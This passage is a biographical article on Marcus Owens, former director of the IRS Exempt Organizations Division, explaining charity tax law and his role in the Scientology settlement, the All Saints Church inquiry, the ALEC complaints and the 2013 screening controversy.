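# Marcus Owens, nonprofit tax lawyer and former IRS director

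## Owens's career in outline and the law of tax-exempt organizations

Marcus S. Owens, who goes by Marc, is an American tax lawyer who advises charities and other nonprofits. From 1990 to 2000 he directed the Internal Revenue Service's (IRS) Exempt Organizations Division, which then ruled on and audited tax-exempt organizations. He has since practiced law in Washington, D.C., and has explained the law of charities to clients, students, reporters and Congress. Many more people took an interest in that law once OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company that began as a charity, set out to change its structure.

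Owens holds a bachelor's degree from Florida State University and a law degree from Duke, according to *Marcus Owens*, his lecturer profile at Columbia University. He worked in the IRS's Exempt Organizations Division from 1975 to 2000, the last ten years as its director, according to his testimony to a House subcommittee (Owens, 2019, *Written Testimony of Marcus S. Owens*). After leaving the IRS, he joined Caplin & Drysdale, a Washington law firm (Skoll Foundation, *Marc Owens*). The AICPA's *Marcus S. Owens* lists 15 years of private practice before his next move, so he joined the firm in about 2000. In March 2015, he and a Caplin & Drysdale colleague, Diara Holmes, became partners in the Washington office of Loeb & Loeb (Loeb & Loeb, 2015).

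He is still a partner there but apparently no longer co-chairs the firm's nonprofit practice. Loeb & Loeb (2025) called him co-chair in February 2025, and an undated biography, Loeb & Loeb's *Marc S. Owens*, does too. The newest listing names Holmes as co-chair and Owens only as "Partner". It appears on the web page of the old hiring announcement, Loeb & Loeb's *Former Head of IRS Exempt Orgs Division Marcus S. Owens* (2015), which now carries firm news from 2026.

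### What a charity gains and gives up

The division Owens ran dealt with many kinds of tax-exempt organizations. In *Frequently Asked Questions About Tax-Exempt Organizations*, a guide from the research service that advises Congress, Chung (2026) counts more than thirty kinds in the tax code, including labor unions and social clubs. The kind most people have in mind is the 501(c)(3) organization, named after a section of the code. It must be organized and operated exclusively for religious, charitable, scientific, educational or a few similar purposes.

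People often call tax-exempt organizations "nonprofits", but nonprofit status and tax exemption are legally separate. People set up nonprofit corporations under state law. To be exempt from federal income tax, a nonprofit must also meet federal conditions and, in some cases, apply to the IRS.

A 501(c)(3) organization is tax-exempt, and its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, within limits. A gift therefore costs the donor less than the charity receives. Donors to a 501(c)(4) organization, a "social welfare" group that may pursue many of the same purposes, generally cannot deduct their gifts.

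In return, a charity must limit its political activity. Lobbying may make up "no substantial part" of its activities, which courts have judged by how much time the charity spends on lobbying and how important lobbying is to its purpose. It may not take part in election campaigns at all. A group that wants to do both charitable and political work often sets up a separate organization for each, and must then keep the charity's resources out of the other's campaigns. A charity also may not pursue a purpose that is illegal or contrary to established public policy. The Supreme Court applied that principle in *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983), holding that private schools that practiced racial discrimination had no right to exemption.

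A charity also has no owners. Its founders may run it and draw a reasonable salary, but they cannot take dividends or divide up what is left when it closes. Under the IRS's *Organizational test*, a charity must dedicate its assets permanently to an exempt purpose. If it dissolves, the Treasury regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires its property to go to another exempt purpose or to a government for public use, or a court may pass the property to the organization that can best carry on the charity's general purposes. A charter that would give the remainder to the members fails the test from the start.

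Without such a rule, a founder could collect deductible gifts for twenty years, pay no tax on the income from investing them, and then close the charity and keep the money. The idea is older than the income tax. In his 2019 testimony, Owens traced the standards for charities back at least 500 years in English law and found the wording of the modern Treasury regulations strikingly close to the preamble of an English statute of 1601.

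A charity may still sell property that is permanently dedicated to charitable purposes. If a hospital sells a building to a company, the money replaces the building as charitable property, so the price is crucial. The usual standard is fair market value, the price a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on if both were informed and neither was under compulsion. A sale at that price leaves the hospital with as much to spend on its purposes as before, but if it sells for less, the difference has left charitable use. The legal consequences then depend heavily on who bought the building.

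### Private inurement and private benefit

Suppose a charity sells land with a fair market value of $1 million to a director's daughter for $700,000. The director's family has gained $300,000 at the charity's expense. This is private inurement, a charity's earnings going to its insiders, which section 501(c)(3) forbids. The statute uses the phrase "net earnings", but the IRS and the courts interpret it broadly. The IRS's *Exempt Organizations Technical Guide TG 3-8* (2025), a reference work without the force of law, applies the phrase to almost any use of a charity's assets by an insider, apart from reasonable pay and deals at arm's length. Its examples include sales below fair market value.

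A federal appeals court held in *United Cancer Council v. Commissioner* (1999) that whether someone is an insider depends on who really has control, not on job titles or the organization chart. A payment can also be improper even if it is called compensation. The officers of John Marshall Law School took interest-free loans, scholarships for their dependents and money for personal expenses, and then tried to pass these off as reasonable compensation. In 1981 the Court of Claims found inurement and upheld the loss of the school's exemption.

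The director in the example could not defend the deal by pointing out that the charity had paid only $100,000 for the land and so made a large profit. Under the IRS guide, the test is whether the people in control protected the charity's interests at every stage. The quality of the charity's work is no defense, and the IRS treats any amount of inurement as grounds for revoking exemption. In practice the rule is a little less absolute. The Congressional Research Service's *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026) describes courts as generally strict, but it also records that the IRS has found no inurement in certain situations by using reasoning like the more forgiving kind it applies to outsiders.

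If the charity instead sells the same land at the same price to a buyer with no tie to anyone who runs the charity, there is no insider and so no inurement. Yet a private party is $300,000 better off at the charity's expense, which can amount to private benefit. The prohibition on private benefit comes from a different part of the statute, the requirement that a charity operate "exclusively" for its exempt purposes, and it covers gains to anybody, insider or not. A private benefit is permissible if it is incidental, which depends on its nature and size compared with the public good that the charity achieves. The charity has a respectable argument if it took the lower price because the buyer agreed to build a clinic that the neighborhood lacked, but a much weaker one if it was doing a favor for a developer.

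Even then, a large charity would probably not lose its exemption over one cheap sale to a stranger, since the IRS looks at an organization's main activities when it applies this rule. The charities that private benefit disqualifies tend to be those whose whole operation serves a narrow group. The Congressional Research Service cites a Tax Court decision against an organization that provided burial benefits only to its elderly, dues-paying members. It also gives the example of a society for the study of history and immigration that researches a single family's genealogy and has only members of that family.

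### Public charities and private foundations

Every 501(c)(3) organization is either a public charity or a private foundation. A public charity usually gets its money from many sources and tends to serve its beneficiaries directly, as a food bank or a university does. A private foundation typically gets its money from one family, company or small group of donors, who often control it closely, and it mostly makes grants to other organizations. The law presumes that a new 501(c)(3) organization is a private foundation unless it shows that it qualifies as a public charity. Some qualify without broad public support because they are "supporting organizations" with close ties to another public charity.

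Congress put private foundations under tighter rules than public charities because a small group that controls a large fund has more opportunity to abuse it. Foundations face penalty taxes if they pay out too little each year, hold too large a stake in a business, make investments that endanger their charitable purpose or fail to keep track of certain grants. The rules on dealings with insiders are also stricter. When an insider of a public charity receives more than he or she gives in return, the deal is called an excess benefit transaction, and the tax falls on the excess. Foundations were once held to an arm's-length standard, which critics called subjective and hard to administer. In 1969 Congress replaced it with a tax on "self-dealing", which covers most sales, loans and leases between a foundation and its insiders, even when the foundation gets full value.

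The land sale to the director's daughter shows how much the two regimes differ. The sums below use the rates that the Congressional Research Service lists.

| | If the seller is a public charity | If the seller is a private foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Amount subject to tax | $300,000, the discount | $1,000,000, the land's full value |
| First tax on the daughter | $75,000 (25%) | $100,000 (10%) |
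| Further tax on her if nobody corrects the deal in time | $600,000 (200%) | $2,000,000 (200%) |
| First tax on a director who knowingly took part | $20,000 (the cap; 10% would be $30,000) | $20,000 (the cap; 5% would be $50,000) |
| Tax if she had paid the full $1,000,000 | None | Still due |

A director does not owe the tax in either column if the participation was not willful and had a reasonable cause. The second tax on the buyer is twice the discount, and it exists mainly to pressure the buyer into repaying the discount to avoid it.

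### Who enforces the rules

These taxes give the IRS a penalty short of revocation. When an insider deal involves a public charity, the IRS may tax the insider, revoke the charity's exemption, or do both. Revocation alone is a clumsy remedy for such deals because it penalizes the charity, which has already lost money, and leaves the insider with the gain. But the taxes apply only to insiders, their families and entities they control, along with certain donors to supporting organizations. The IRS has no comparable tax on the stranger who bought the land cheaply, so it can respond to that kind of private benefit only with revocation or a warning.

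The agency sees few of these deals in any case. Owens told Congress that the IRS received 1,603,499 returns from tax-exempt organizations in fiscal year 2018 and examined 2,816, or about one in 570. He cautioned that the two figures were not strictly comparable, partly because many of the returns were brief filings by very small groups. The agency has since shrunk. *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS* (Williamson and Chen, 2026) reports that it lost a quarter of its workforce in 2025.

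Despite having fewer staff, the IRS proposed a rule in September 2026 under which as many as 18,000 private schools could lose their exemption over racially based diversity policies, according to Law360's *IRS Moves To Strip Schools' Tax Exemptions Over DEI Policies*. The same month, in a letter on the Senate Finance Committee's website (2026), senators objected to reported plans by Treasury officials to revoke the exemptions of left-leaning groups before the midterm elections. They pointed out that federal law makes it a crime for senior executive branch officials to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer.

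State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the states, address the same conduct by protecting the charity's property. A charity has no shareholders to sue over a bad sale, and the people it serves are usually too numerous and scattered to sue, so the attorney general acts in court on the public's behalf. The details vary by state, but an attorney general can typically ask a judge to block or undo a sale, make directors repay a loss, or remove them. *Organizational Test*, a training text for IRS staff, explains that the charter provisions a charity needs for federal exemption also expose it to enforcement by state authorities and the courts.

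In the example, the IRS would ask whether the daughter owes tax and whether the charity should keep its exemption. The attorney general would try to recover the land or the missing $300,000. If the buyer was a stranger who acted in good faith, the attorney general would more likely pursue the directors who sold too cheaply. If the IRS revokes the exemption, the organization starts to owe income tax, but state law still binds its land and money to the purposes for which it received them.

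## Directing the IRS Exempt Organizations Division, 1990 to 2000

Loeb & Loeb, Owens's law firm, says that as director he was the "chief decision maker" on how the IRS issued rulings and enforced the law for exempt organizations, political groups and tax-exempt bonds. Government records from the period support this claim much better for rulings than for enforcement. The fullest independent account is the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Report of Investigation of Allegations* (2000), for which congressional staff interviewed 57 current and former IRS employees.

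### What the director controlled

Owens ran a headquarters division of about 90 people in Washington. He worked under an assistant commissioner responsible for both exempt organizations and employee pension plans. Most of the IRS staff who dealt with charities worked in five "key district offices" around the country. Neither Owens nor the assistant commissioner had direct authority over those offices, which answered to district directors and regional commissioners.

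The division's main power was over new legal questions. In March 1997, Owens explained under oath to IRS inspectors how the IRS handled applications for tax exemption, according to the agency's *Memorandum of Interview* (1997). About 70,000 organizations applied each year, and the district offices handled most of the applications. They sent about 2,000 (3%) to Owens's division at headquarters because the cases had no clear precedent or were large and complex. A simple application took 30 to 60 days, but a difficult one could take several years.

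The division also had more independence than most IRS offices that issued rulings. Rulings in other areas of tax went through the chief counsel, the agency's top lawyer, but rulings on exempt organizations went through the commissioner's side of the agency, and the division could often decide for itself whether to consult counsel. Counsel still had to approve every final revocation of an exemption and every denial of 501(c)(3) status. Counsel's lawyers also took the lead in drafting regulations, while the division drafted revenue rulings, which are published statements of how the IRS applies the law to particular facts.

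Owens had less power over audits. His division drafted the exempt-organizations part of an annual work plan, which set how the district offices should divide their time. In 1997 the priorities included large universities and hospitals, social clubs, tax-exempt bonds and organizations that ran gambling. The district offices then chose which organizations to audit. Owens told the inspectors that he had never directed an office to open a particular audit because of a tip, and that the offices could even decline to audit the samples that headquarters sent them for national projects. But the Joint Committee on Taxation staff said the offices generally had to audit those returns. Even so, headquarters had little room to single anyone out, because it chose the samples to be statistically representative of a type of organization.

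The IRS experimented with giving headquarters more control. For seven months in 1994, the Los Angeles district director reported to the assistant commissioner on exempt organizations instead of the regional commissioner. The officials involved wanted to make the arrangement permanent, but other regional commissioners objected. According to a former assistant commissioner, they wanted a layer of management between headquarters and individual cases so that nobody could accuse the commissioner of ordering an audit.

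Between 1990 and 1998, annual returns from tax-exempt organizations rose from 348,885 to 644,496, while the IRS's budget for overseeing these organizations rose from $46.5 million to $59.2 million. Spending per return fell from about $133 to $92, before adjusting for inflation.

### Congress and the allegations of political bias

According to the firm's biography, Owens was also the IRS's primary liaison on exempt organizations with Congress, other federal agencies and state regulators. The IRS interview records include two examples of his work with Congress in 1996. He and a colleague briefed the staff of Bill Archer, chairman of the House Ways and Means Committee, on the audit of the Western Center for Journalism, a nonprofit critical of the Clinton administration. He and the assistant commissioner also supplied a figure for a letter to Congressman Charles Rangel: political activity was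 an issue in the cases of at least 50 organizations under audit or awaiting a ruling.

Both inquiries came amid accusations in news reports that the IRS was auditing the administration's opponents and sparing its friends. Owens told the inspectors that White House officials had contacted him twice, asking for information about an organization or a proceeding but not requesting any action.

The Joint Committee's staff investigated the accusations and reviewed the complete files of 83 organizations and individuals. They found no credible evidence that political views had affected audits or exemption rulings, or that administration officials had intervened in choosing whom to audit. They found that headquarters had been unacceptably slow with one application, and that exchanges with counsel had caused long delays in other cases. An internal IRS inquiry, released by the conservative legal group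 Judicial Watch (2014), had found that weak controls could make the process look open to manipulation. The congressional finding carries more weight than the denials of IRS executives because the staff could read confidential tax files. But taxpayer privacy law barred the staff from publishing what they found in individual cases, so outsiders cannot check their judgment.

### The Scientology settlement

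The IRS bypassed Owens in deciding the most disputed exemption of the decade, the Church of Scientology's. It had revoked the mother church's exemption in 1967, on the grounds that the church was a commercial operation run for the benefit of its founder, L. Ron Hubbard. Courts repeatedly sided with the agency. The church and its members at one time had more than 50 lawsuits pending against the IRS and its officials.

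Douglas Frantz of The New York Times reconstructed the settlement in March 1997. In October 1991 the church's leader, David Miscavige, met the IRS commissioner, Fred Goldberg, and offered to drop the lawsuits in exchange for exemptions. Goldberg set up a five-member committee to negotiate outside the agency's normal procedures. He left the IRS in January 1992, but the talks went on until the two sides reached an agreement in August 1993. That October the church announced that it had received 30 letters exempting 153 corporate entities, according to The Seattle Times' *IRS, Scientology End Their 'Wars'* (1993). The terms stayed secret until 1997. The church had agreed to pay $12.5 million and drop its lawsuits, and the IRS had agreed to end its audits, according to The Seattle Times' *Scientologists' Deal With IRS* (1997).

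Owens was not on the committee. Its chairman, Howard Schoenfeld, worked for the assistant commissioner, and three of the other members came from the chief counsel's office. Sworn testimony about Owens's role emerged when Tax Analysts, a nonprofit publisher, sued to obtain the agreement. *Details about IRS Closing Agreement emerge* (Streckfus, 1994), a collection that also includes a 1995 article on the testimony, reports that Owens was recused from the Scientology applications but gives no reason. Schoenfeld told the specialists in Owens's division to check only the procedural side of the applications and not to consider private inurement or private benefit, because the committee had already settled those issues.

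When lawyers asked Owens who had made the final decision, he answered, "I don't know." He said he would find such an instruction to the specialists unusual. He also disagreed with his superiors about disclosure. In 1992 the assistant commissioner had written to the church that only some of its material would need to go into the public file, and offered to discuss which. Schoenfeld testified that this was consistent with IRS policy, but Owens testified that it was inconsistent with his division's policy, which required the public file to include every document the two sides exchanged in processing an application.

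In its 1993 exemption application, the Church of Scientology accused "hardliners" at IRS headquarters, "such as Marcus Owens", of sabotaging an earlier round of talks. This allegation comes from a party that had been fighting the IRS for decades. In the same application, the church attributed the breakdown more specifically to its discovery that IRS agents in Los Angeles had interviewed a former Scientology official who was suing the church.

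Critics objected to the outcome and the secrecy. In 1992, midway through the talks, a federal court had upheld the IRS's refusal to exempt one of the Scientology entities. Lawrence Gibbs, Goldberg's predecessor as commissioner, told Frantz that the reversal was "very surprising", and more so without full disclosure. The agreement also let Scientologists deduct payments for the church's counseling sessions, although the Supreme Court had ruled against such deductions in 1989. *Couple Lose Bid for Tax Refund Tied to Tuition* reports that a federal appeals court later criticized the IRS for refusing to disclose the terms.

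The publisher's lawyers argued that the law already made the agreement public. Their *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff Tax Analysts' Motion* (Lehrfeld, Stern and Dobrovir, 1995) relied on a statute that opens to inspection any document the IRS has "issued" in connection with a successful application. They reasoned that the IRS issues such an agreement when it mails a signed copy to the taxpayer, because its own regulations treat mailing as issuing.

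On December 31, 1997, the IRS (1997) replied in a statement that the church had shown that it operated exclusively for religious and charitable purposes and had supplied extensive information about its finances. It said the law prohibited the agency from disclosing such agreements without authorization. A senior official who took part in the talks told Frantz the committee was satisfied that the church had removed the members responsible for crimes against the government in the 1970s, that its money went to exempt purposes, and that nobody was getting rich from it now that Hubbard was dead. Those are the right points to check in an exemption case, but the specialists who would normally have checked them had instructions not to.

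### Section 4958 and the tax on excess benefits

While the committee was finishing its work on Scientology, Congress was examining how the IRS dealt with insiders who enriched themselves at other charities. A House subcommittee held two hearings in 1993 and a third in March 1994, published as the House Ways and Means Committee's *U.S. Department of the Treasury's Proposals to Improve Compliance by Tax-Exempt Organizations* (1994). At the third, Leslie Samuels, the Treasury's assistant secretary for tax policy, testified that if a large university overpaid an officer, the IRS could only revoke the university's exemption or do nothing.

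Samuels proposed a penalty between those extremes, and a large association of nonprofits had made similar proposals. In 1996 Congress enacted section 4958 of the tax code, which created the taxes on excess benefit transactions. The rule came from Congress and the Treasury. Owens's division was responsible for administering the new taxes, as he told Congress in 2019.

Suppose the president of a public charity buys a building from it for $8 million when the fair market value is $10 million. The excess benefit is $2 million. The president owes a first tax of 25% of that, or $500,000, and must also repay the $2 million to the charity with interest. Excluding interest, the president pays a total of $10.5 million for a $10 million building.

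If the president does not return the money in time, a second tax of 200%, or $4 million, brings the total tax to $4.5 million, more than twice the original gain. The taxes go to the Treasury, so the charity would still be $2 million short and might have to sue to recover it.

All these sums depend on the appraisal, so a dispute under section 4958 can become a disagreement between appraisers. If the building was in fact worth $9 million, the excess benefit is $1 million and every figure for tax and repayment falls by half.

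### Revenue Ruling 98-15 and control of a joint venture

Nonprofit hospitals formed joint ventures with for-profit hospital chains in the 1990s, and many people feared that these charities were giving businesses control of their work, even if they received full value for their assets. The IRS responded in March 1998 with Revenue Ruling 98-15, which compares two hypothetical hospitals (IRS, 1998).

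In both examples, a charity that owns a hospital needs money and forms a new company with a for-profit partner. The charity contributes its hospital and all its other operating assets. Each partner receives a share equal in value to what it put in, so the price is fair, and they divide the profits in the same proportions. Both charities plan to spend their profits on grants for health care, including care for the poor, but only one keeps its exemption.

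| | Charity that keeps its exemption | Charity that loses its exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Board of the joint venture | Three members chosen by the charity, two by the for-profit partner | Three members chosen by each |
| Duty in the governing documents | Promote the community's health, even at the expense of profit | Run health care facilities, with no binding charitable duty |
| Day-to-day manager | An independent company | A subsidiary of the for-profit partner |
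| Renewal of the manager's contract | By mutual consent | At the manager's choice |
| Top executives | Selected by a majority of the board | Two people who used to work for the for-profit partner, whom the charity agrees in advance to accept |

For tax purposes, a partnership's activities often count as those of its partners, so the IRS judged each charity by how the joint venture ran the hospital. A charity could keep its exemption only if the arrangement let it act exclusively for its charitable purpose, with no more than an incidental benefit to the for-profit partner.

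The first charity meets that test because its three board members can outvote the for-profit partner's two on budgets, the sale of facilities and changes in the hospital's services. The governing documents also require the partner's appointees to put the community's health ahead of profit.

The second charity can block a major decision but cannot make one alone. If it wants the hospital to start a program for a new health need, it needs the support of at least one of the for-profit partner's appointees, who have no duty to put the community first. If the board deadlocks, a manager owned by the for-profit partner continues to run the hospital and can sign all but unusually large contracts without asking the board. The charity's board members also get most of their information from executives with ties to the for-profit partner. The IRS concluded that, under these conditions, the charity could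 not show that the hospital would serve charitable purposes.

A majority on the board may not be enough. The IRS cited *est of Hawaii v. Commissioner* (1979), in which the Tax Court denied exemption to a nonprofit that several businesses controlled through contracts, though they had no formal control over its structure. The decision did not depend on whether the businesses' fees were reasonable. The ruling's two examples differ in so many ways that they do not settle the cases in between, such as an equally divided board with a strong charitable duty and an independent manager.

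The ruling lists Judith Kindell, a member of Owens's division, as its principal author. Lawyers in the chief counsel's office reviewed such rulings extensively, so it was not Owens's personal decision, but it came from his staff and he defended it in public. At the National Press Club in May 1998, he said the ruling was meant to ensure that charities used their proceeds for charitable purposes without giving substantial private benefits, according to Tax Notes' *Owens* (1998). He added that it was relevant to other charities planning joint ventures with businesses, as OpenAI's nonprofit would do two decades later.

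A representative of about 150 boards welcomed the ruling in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *IRS Rules on Hospital Partnerships*, arguing that hospital chains had been getting as much control as full owners for about half the price of a takeover. Nonprofit hospitals objected that they sometimes needed such partnerships to stay competitive, and no existing joint venture of this kind had yet met the standard, according to California Healthline's *Hospital Joint Ventures*. In Virginia, the hospital chain Columbia/HCA and the Arlington Health Foundation dissolved their joint venture without an audit because they had agreed beforehand to separate if the IRS would not approve it, Berger explains in *Rev. Rul. 98-15's impact*.

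## Private practice and public commentary since 2000

After leaving the IRS, Owens began to represent the kinds of organizations he had regulated. His clients include charities, private foundations, trade associations and lobbying groups, according to his profile at Loeb & Loeb. He advises some on how to set up a charity and apply for tax exemption, how much they can pay an executive without incurring excise taxes, or how to work on public policy without breaking the limits on lobbying and campaigning. He also advises on grants to foreign organizations and on investments that foundations make for charitable purposes. Other clients are already under investigation by the IRS or a state attorney general when they hire him.

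Owens and Diara Holmes moved to Loeb & Loeb in March 2015, after practicing together at Caplin & Drysdale for more than a decade. The firm said that their clients included universities, religious organizations and foreign charities, and that Owens often served as an expert witness on nonprofit law. The two also led an American Bar Association subcommittee on audits and appeals involving exempt organizations.

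Owens teaches nonprofit law to non-lawyers at Columbia University, which lists four of his articles. They are "Keep Those Tweets" (2012, with Kate Deal), on social media; "Litigation as a Tool for Achieving Public Policy Goals" (2014); "International Grantmaking by US Foundations" (2015); and "Zuckerberg's Delight" (2016), in the journal *Taxation of Exempts*. The directory *The Best Lawyers in America* named him Washington's nonprofit "Lawyer of the Year" for 2022 and 2024.

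Most of a tax lawyer's work is confidential, but Owens's best-known case is public, largely because his client, a California church, chose to fight the IRS openly.

### The All Saints Church inquiry

On October 31, 2004, two days before the presidential election, the Rev. George Regas gave a guest sermon at All Saints Episcopal Church in Pasadena, a liberal congregation of about 3,500 that he had once led. He imagined Jesus debating President George W. Bush and the Democratic candidate, Senator John Kerry. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *IRS Investigates Church for Possible Politicking in 2004 Campaign* quotes him telling Bush, in Jesus's voice, that "your doctrine of preemptive war is a failed doctrine." Regas urged his listeners to vote their values and asked, "Who is to be trusted as the world's chief peacemaker?" But he also criticized Kerry, and The Christian Century reports that he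 said "good people of profound faith" would support either man.

The IRS notified the church on June 9, 2005, that the sermon might have broken the rules on campaigning, according to The Christian Century. The agency had learned of the sermon from a newspaper article. The church hired Owens and started a publicity campaign.

The ban on campaigning by 501(c)(3) organizations dates from 1954. The Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives also irked by IRS probe of churches* explains that the ban covers endorsements, donations, fundraising and any other activity that may help or hurt a particular candidate. Churches may still speak about public issues and, within the limits on lobbying, support ballot measures. A sermon against a war is therefore normally lawful, but it is harder to classify when the war is a central issue in an election two days away and the preacher addresses the candidates by name.

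Congress also made churches harder to audit than other charities. The Tax Adviser's *Preaching Tax Compliance* (2008) sets out the procedure in section 7611 of the tax code. The IRS may open an inquiry only if a high-level Treasury official reasonably believes, from facts recorded in writing, that the church may not qualify for exemption or may be running an unrelated business. The IRS must then explain its concerns to the church and offer a conference where the church can respond before it begins a formal examination, which is limited to relevant records. The IRS must finish the examination within two years and normally cannot examine the same church again for another five.

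Owens argued that the IRS had failed at the first step. In a December 2005 letter to the agency, excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *All Saints Church's Attorney Claims IRS Violated § 7611* (2005), he pointed out that the statute defines a high-level official as someone ranking at least as high as the chief IRS officer for a region. Yet a March 2005 IRS memorandum had assigned the "reasonable belief" decision to a committee of senior examiners, classification specialists and group managers. Owens called them first-line technical employees. He also said the IRS had never adequately explained why it believed the church had intervened in the campaign.

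The IRS replied in the Los Angeles Times that high-level officials still rigorously reviewed church audits. That seems inconsistent with the memorandum, which said explicitly that the committee would make the decision. Even if senior officials reviewed a case afterward, section 7611 requires one of them to form the belief before the inquiry starts.

The church's case on the sermon was weaker. All Saints argued that it had long been political without being partisan, and that the IRS's position would prevent it from preaching its core values whenever they touched on an election. In the same letter, Owens asked whether a pastor could discuss "thou shalt not kill" in the context of the Iraq war without tax consequences. Steven Miller, the IRS official in charge of exempt organizations, answered the free-speech argument by saying that the courts protected speech but gave nobody a right to tax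 exemption. If the ban covers anything that may hurt a candidate, Regas's attack on Bush's war policy probably broke it, despite his disclaimers. But as Owens's question suggested, many other election-year sermons would break it too.

Some of the church's supporters suspected a political motive. Robert Edgar, the general secretary of the National Council of Churches, thought the inquiry looked like a "witch hunt" against progressives. Owens told Dart, who was writing for The Christian Century, "I doubt it's politically motivated," and blamed inattentive senior management at the IRS. The IRS was examining more than 60 organizations over the 2004 campaign, and the complaints behind its project concerned candidates of both parties, which supports Owens's view.

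In September 2006 the IRS issued two summonses for documents and for testimony from the church's rector, the priest in charge. The church refused to comply. Owens explained to Blum, in *Redemption v. Exemption*, that the IRS could refer the case to the Justice Department, which could ask a federal court to enforce the summonses. He said the church would risk fines or worse only if it then defied the court.

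On September 10, 2007, the IRS closed the inquiry without a penalty but told the church that it had "intervened in the 2004 presidential election campaign," according to Baptist News Global's *California church leaders question IRS investigation into war sermon* (2007). The agency noted that the intervention appeared to be isolated and that the church had policies to prevent it. The rector, Edwin Bacon, complained that the IRS had not explained its conclusion and had left other congregations no clearer about the rules. The church asked for an apology and referred the matter to the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration.

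Owens's client, a church, kept its tax exemption, but no court ruled on either of his main arguments. The defense cost $275,000. According to The Tax Adviser, the church could probably have settled early in exchange for an advisory letter. Colleges now face a similar choice over the IRS's proposed rule on diversity policies. In *Wesleyan president calls Trump's tax-exempt proposal 'extraordinary overreach'* (Al-Waheidi, 2026), Wesleyan University's president says schools are changing their programs to avoid legal battles that would cost millions.

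The law on political sermons is still unsettled. In July 2025 the IRS agreed with a group of religious organizations that a church could speak to its congregation about politics during a service without losing its tax exemption. *IRS Loses Bid to Approve Deal Allowing Church Political Speech* (Matheson, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Texas dismissed the case in March 2026, finding that he had no power to approve the deal because federal law generally bars lawsuits that would restrain tax collection. The Justice Department defended the agreement on appeal that September, according to Christianity Daily's *DOJ Defends IRS Agreement Limiting Johnson Amendment Enforcement for Churches*.

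The ban is still law, though the IRS seldom enforces it against churches. A church that endorses a candidate in 2026 is relying on the next administration to be equally lenient. Brian Galle, a law professor interviewed for Bloomberg Law's *Church Political Speech Leeway Shifts to IRS After Court Ruling* (2026), warned that the IRS has three years to act, so officials who take office in January 2029 could still pursue the church.

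### Complaints against ALEC

In 2012 Owens filed two complaints asking the IRS to investigate the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative 501(c)(3) organization that brings companies and state lawmakers together to draft legislation. His client was Clergy Voice, a group of progressive ministers in Ohio. The Christian Century's *Clergy seek IRS probe of D.C. boarding house* (2010) mentions earlier complaints by the group, against conservatives in Ohio in 2006 and 2008 and over a Washington house used by conservative members of Congress.

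In the first ALEC complaint, in June 2012, Owens asked the IRS to revoke the organization's exemption. ALEC had reported no lobbying for 2008 and 2009, although two of its lawyers were registered lobbyists in North Dakota, according to Roll Call's *Former IRS Official Demands Investigation of ALEC* (2012). Owens also objected to company-funded "scholarships" that paid for lawmakers to attend ALEC's events. A drug industry association had reported giving $350,000 to the Wisconsin scholarship fund in 2010. Owens argued that ALEC was providing improper benefits to both its donors and the lawmakers.

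In October, Owens added evidence he called "the proverbial smoking gun." ALEC told a Wisconsin state board in 2010 that it raised and distributed the scholarship money itself, but told the IRS in 2012 that it had no control over how the money was spent, according to Roll Call's *Former IRS Official Accuses ALEC of Lying About Assets* (2012). "We think they were lying to the IRS," Owens said.

ALEC called the October letter a "nuisance complaint" and "a tired attack from the usual suspects." Its officials said it did not lobby, citing the tax code's exception for nonpartisan research and analysis. Its treasurer, a Republican state senator, had said earlier that year that similar organizations were common and that ALEC stood out only for being conservative.

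If Owens described the two statements accurately, they contradict each other, and ALEC did not explain why when it replied. But a false statement about who controlled the travel money would not prove that lobbying made up a substantial part of ALEC's work. The IRS does not comment on individual cases, so it did not say whether it would act.

It was also fair to ask whether Owens was biased, since his firm had represented Common Cause, another critic of ALEC. Owens told Roll Call that he was a registered Democrat but made no political contributions and took no part in party events.

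### The 2013 dispute over screening political groups

Reporters regularly ask Owens to explain the IRS. Loeb & Loeb's *How Mobil Pushed Its Oil Agenda Through Charitable Giving* (2019) notes that the Guardian quoted him on corporate foundations in an article about the oil company Mobil. In Loeb & Loeb's *Executive at a Texas Foster Placement Agency Kept Job Despite Sex Abuse* (2022), he comments on a charity whose tax return left out someone who claimed to be its chief executive. He thought the omission could trigger an audit and compared it to listing a dog as a dependent.

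His most revealing comments date from May 2013, during a national scandal over his old division. On May 14 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported that IRS employees in Cincinnati had used "inappropriate" criteria to screen applications for tax exemption, according to House Oversight Committee Democrats' *No Evidence of White House Involvement or Political Motivation* (2014). The employees had singled out groups whose names included terms such as "Tea Party," a conservative protest movement. Many of these groups wanted 501(c)(4) status, which allows some campaigning as long as politics is not the group's primary purpose.

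Owens criticized how the IRS screened applications but defended the need to screen them. In an NPR interview, published by KAXE as *Strict Firewall Exists Between IRS And White House* (2013), he called the criteria "improper, or probably ineffective." He said the IRS had too little money to read every application closely, and that time spent on a Little League's application was wasted. He suggested looking for groups formed within a year of an election or staffed by political operatives. Those criteria would apply equally to left and right, and they are better evidence of what a group will do than its name.

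He also disputed a Republican account of the scandal. At a House hearing, Congressman Paul Ryan had cited a left-leaning group, Chattanooga Organized for Action, that won its exemption faster than Tea Party groups did. "I think he was stretching things," Owens told the Chattanooga Times Free Press. The group had waited nearly two years for 501(c)(3) status, while the Chattanooga Tea Party waited about three years for 501(c)(4) status, which has different rules and a different application. Ryan's spokesman did not dispute Owens's point but said the congressman had wanted to highlight discrepancies in how the IRS treated groups.

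A later Senate investigation found that IRS managers had failed to control or guide the processing of applications between 2010 and 2013. Both parties accepted that finding but disagreed about political bias, according to Tax Notes' *Hatch, Wyden at Odds Over IRS Investigation Report Conclusions*.

Owens predicted on NPR that the affair would drive out experienced staff, delay the IRS's work on nonprofits and weaken its enforcement. The affair also had a lasting effect on the rules. His Loeb & Loeb colleague Meghan Biss said in 2025 that Congress had used spending bills since at least 2015 to stop the IRS from issuing guidance on how much campaigning is too much.

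### A proposal to split the IRS

By then Owens had concluded that the IRS was the wrong kind of agency to oversee nonprofits. He made the argument at a conference on February 21, 2025, as the agency prepared to dismiss thousands of employees. According to Checkpoint News, a Thomson Reuters service, he said that the IRS exists to raise money for the government, whereas its work on exempt organizations is regulation and brings in little tax.

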